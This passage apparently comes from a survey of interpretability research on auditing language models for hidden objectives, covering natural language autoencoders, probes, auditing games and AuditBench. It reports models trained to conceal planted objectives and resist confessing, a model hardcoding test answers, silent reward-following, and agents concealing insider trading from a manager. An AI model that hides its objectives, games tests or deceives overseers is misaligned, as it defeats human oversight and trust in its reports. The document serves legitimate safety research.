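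Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this case as the best available standard for testing an explanation, but they note that the features belong to a substitute network, which researchers trained to imitate Claude and built so that people could inspect its parts. Two networks can give the same answers by different routes, so a feature of the substitute may correspond to nothing in Claude. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by observing the effect of the change in Claude itself. A badly mistaken substitute would probably have predicted an answer that Claude didn't give.

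Texas is also a step toward an answer, not an objective. Anyone who asks about Dallas knows to look for Texas, but an auditor searching for an unknown objective doesn't know which internal state to look for. Tracing features also takes a lot of work for each prompt, so a quicker way to get ideas about what an internal state might represent would be useful.

### Putting an activation into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have language models write the descriptions. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

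1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation *h*, a long list of numbers, at one layer and one position in the text.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages, without seeing *h*, and produces its own activation *ĥ*.
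4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* smaller.

The fourth step doesn't require the passages to be readable or true. To make them readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model might be thinking at each point. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to that style.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation). If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The team's NLAs reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

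One experiment used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 often followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

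A stricter version replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhymes, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. It may have failed in Opus 4.6 because the plan is at another layer or spread over several positions.

In an experiment more directly about objectives, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edited text didn't ask for odd numbers, so this edit can't have worked simply by supplying the answer,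 as the mouse edit might have. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added difference may work like a new instruction, so that the model responds as if someone had told it that it would lose points for even numbers. One could test this by adding the same difference to a run whose prompt never mentioned a reward. If the model then avoided even numbers, the difference would be supplying the belief, and the experiment would be weak evidence of what the model had believed before.

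### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that a text can get a good reconstruction score by indicating which activation to rebuild, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description of a state with two parts: that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate it, and that the model is using it to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Changing the state would distinguish the three versions, since only the original predicts that the model would then stop softening bad news.

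The same problem could arise with the booking agent. The descriptions "a list of hotel prices; the agent is looking for the lowest" and "a list of hotel prices; the agent is working out what its evaluators will reward" might lead to nearly the same rebuilt activation, because most of the activation encodes the prices.

The mouse and penalty experiments seem to count against this argument, since editing a few words changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor produced a different activation from the edited words, and that the model's new behavior, not the reconstruction score, showed what the activation does. This reply seems right. The experiments support the descriptions because they include an intervention, as the Dallas case does.

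Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from the descriptions. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim hurt more if its subject was related. If the score measured truth, the subject of a false claim shouldn't matter. We would expect this result if the score measures how close the words bring the reconstructor to the right activation. All of these claims were about the model's input text, such as which Korean king it mentioned, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state does.

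A later experiment shows that an NLA can score well even when few of its claims are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes two NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from the usual summaries, the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After training, the first explained 70 percent of the variance and the second 68 percent, although 99.3 percent of the second one's claims were false or nonsensical. Even in the first NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent while its reconstructions improved.

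One reason is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third, which started from only the final passage of each summary, about that last word, reached 67 percent. NLAs for larger models are more accurate. For Opus 4.6, 64 percent of the NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were true, but only 24 percent of its claims about details were.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) find that Qwen3-8B could usually judge a writer's native language or age group better from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that the model held but couldn't report when asked. With longer training, however, they became less useful for judging when a book was written and for showing how the model had solved a math problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.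 Another test was whether the descriptions showed if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is closer to what an auditor needs because it concerns causes. Performance on this test stopped improving early, and changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

An NLA's score has much the same structure as a reproduction test on behavior.

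| | Reproduction test | Reconstruction by an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| What the text has to bring back | The agent's choices | One activation, from one layer and one position |
| Executor | A model that reads the description | The reconstructor |
| Result without useful text | About 50% when guessing between two answers | 0 when always giving the mean activation |
| What a perfect score leaves open | Which objective produced the choices | What the activation does |

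Looking inside the system doesn't by itself solve the original problem, because a surrogate description can fit internal data just as it can fit a log. The NLA's executor also trains with the model that writes the descriptions, so the two could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

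They advise treating the descriptions as sources of hypotheses and testing those by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that such means are missing where people need them most, since nobody knows the true answer for a real model that might have a hidden objective. This overstates the difficulty, because researchers can intervene on a real model without knowing the answer. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing the part of a description that explains a state, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, using the difference to steer the model. For the booking agent, one could change "what its evaluators will reward" to "what costs the traveler least" and see whether the agent stops choosing the $80 listing with the hidden fee. But researchers would still lack a known answer against which to measure how often this procedure goes wrong.

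The same dispute applies to detecting test awareness. In seven sets of tests where Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected an evaluation, NLA descriptions mentioned evaluations in more than 5 percent of transcripts. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the rate and sometimes lowered it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but it might represent how artificial a prompt sounds rather than a belief about being tested. Giving the model an artificial-sounding request that it has good reason to think is real would help distinguish these explanations.

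### Searching for a planted objective

An *auditing game* tests methods on a model whose objective the organizers know but the auditors don't. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of pleasing reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

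Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the search on a version of this model with an AI agent as auditor. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's description of the model's activations labeled this a known reward model bias. Another common tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks an activation into components from a learned list. It turned up separate components for individual biases but not the idea that connects them. The NLA didn't noticeably increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it helped them see that the habits might have one cause. Finding a possible shared cause is closer to identifying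 an objective than finding more habits would be.

But the verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model, so it had already learned from the documents about the Oxford study. It might detect a chocolate recipe in the activation and add "known bias" from those documents. An NLA that read a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which is some evidence against this because it suggests that the layer's contents affect the output. An auditor could check this directly by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary model writing a chocolate recipe. An auditor could also test the suspect model for the five biases that the second stage of training left out. A model whose objective is to satisfy reward models should show them too, whereas a model with 47 separate habits would not be expected to.

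A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They installed each behavior through either example conversations or invented documents. They then trained every version to imitate evasive answers so that it wouldn't confess, and also penalized some versions for confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

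| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of its answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering its internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

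The three most successful tools didn't look inside the model. The five that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had only imitated evasive answers. On models whose training penalized confessions, those five tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points.

Internal tools sometimes produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models toward honesty did more harm, because they often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A sparse autoencoder did help the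 agent find a model's bias against AI regulation, which it identified in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. Supplying the start of the model's answer led the agent to find the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

AuditBench mostly measures whether an auditor can find a behavior. "Flatters the user" can be a correct answer whether the model's objective is to win approval or it merely has a habit of flattery. The results therefore show that prompting is a good way to find out what a model does, but not that it is enough to find out why. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviors from narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually.

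Auditors who have a copy of the model from before the suspect training can compare it with the trained model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, and used an NLA to describe the difference. The NLA named the word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's request, so the method worked without the models writing anything. It did worse than the best existing methods at recognizing models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. It also can't reveal an objective that the original model already had, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share.

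### Reading beliefs, plans and goals

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something specific from a model's activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the language model that navigated their grids. One probe predicted whether each square held a wall, the model or the destination, using activations recorded before the model reasoned about its next move. It classified roughly 70 percent of the squares correctly, and its estimates of the model's position and the destination were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

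The team then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on this one. Many of the model's errors may have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from failing to aim for the destination. Some of these matches must be luck, since a map with a misplaced destination makes some wrong moves look right whatever the agent is doing. The model's moves also agreed with the real map more often than with the recovered one, so the probe doesn't show exactly what the model acts on.

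This kind of evidence can still help separate a system's beliefs from its objectives, which behavior alone often can't do. If the booking agent keeps choosing an expensive hotel in Tokyo, a probe that reliably recovered its price estimate would help show whether it misreads yen or prefers that hotel.

Another probe, used to detect plans, predicted the model's next move correctly 66 percent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it was correct only 42 percent of the time, but it predicted sequences of five or more moves better than it did afterwards. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then focus on the next step as it reasons.

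None of this shows that the model uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from finding information in a model. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer at the positions where they had trained their probes, the model's choices didn't change. Replacing activations had an effect only when they did it in every layer at once, either at the positions that held the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing them all at the grid positions is close to giving the model a different map. Even a probe that located the destination perfectly would not show that reaching it was the goal, because an agent trained to avoid that square would also need to know where it is.

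### Naming what the intervention found

Suppose researchers find that the booking agent computes a number for each room, and that the number rises with the room's price. When they raise the number for K's room, the agent books another hotel, and when they lower it, the agent books K again. This happens for every request they try. These results would rule out a lookup table and count heavily against loyalty to K.

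The number could still measure how much the agent dislikes each room, with the agent picking the one it dislikes least, or how much the agent wants each room, with the agent always picking the one it wants least. Both accounts predict the same result for every change to the number, so this intervention can't rule out the second, reversed account any more than the behavioral tests could. Lewis's view of what "want" means would exclude it, but that view doesn't come from the researchers' measurements. Manipulating a state can show that it is real and has effects, as Hacking argued about things seen under a microscope, without settling what to call it.

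Further intervention can help resolve other ambiguities. An agent that wants high grades and believes that grades depend on price would compute the same number as one that wants low prices. If the researchers change that belief so that the agent expects grades to depend on comfort instead, the number should start to fall as comfort rises. In an agent that wants low prices, the number should still depend on price. If the agent does pursue grades, it may value them for themselves or because low grades lead to retraining. To tell which, the researchers would have to find and change its belief about retraining. Each step depends on locating the right state, and a failed test may only mean that they changed the wrong one.

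### Where the objective came from

Even an internal state that plays exactly the right role may have come from the prompt. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) examines this possibility with two models, Gemma and Qwen, playing a trading agent called Alpha. Alpha trades on an insider tip and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the models gave to the honest and false answers before they produced either, so that a random choice of words wouldn't be mistaken for a preference.

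The models favored concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Being able to mislead someone therefore caused a stronger preference for the false answer, though the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. But the preference didn't follow the goal in the prompt. For Gemma, telling Alpha to maximize returns increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them, although an agent pursuing returns should have become more honest in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because there were signs that the models hadn't reliably registered the payoffs.

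In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a motive for hiding the tip, either alone or with a tactic, which was to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. So when the prompt supplied a deceptive strategy, much of the models' strategy came from the prompt. When it didn't, the strategy could have come from training data.

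Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective to be the model's own. A model's responses depend on its training and its input, so an objective from outside can always explain them. But if an objective is the model's own only when nothing outside can explain the responses, a trained model may never meet that standard, since training produced everything in it. A state can organize an agent's choices wherever it came from. People get many of their wants from their upbringing, and we don't usually say those wants belong to someone else.

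The preference's origin still matters for predicting and fixing the agent's behavior. If the booking agent favors K because of a line in its instructions, deleting that line should end the preference, and another company's copy of the agent won't have it. If training produced the preference, it may appear under many different instructions, and the developers will probably have to retrain the agent. The preference could also come from the surrounding software. A program that rejects every booking outside K and prompts the agent to try again could make the agent seem to pursue K persistently, even if nothing in the model favors that chain. The auditor can test for this by running the model without the program. However, as Shkolnikov points out, behavior that persists without such a program doesn't prove that the model has an objective, because a language model keeps producing text until something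 stops it.
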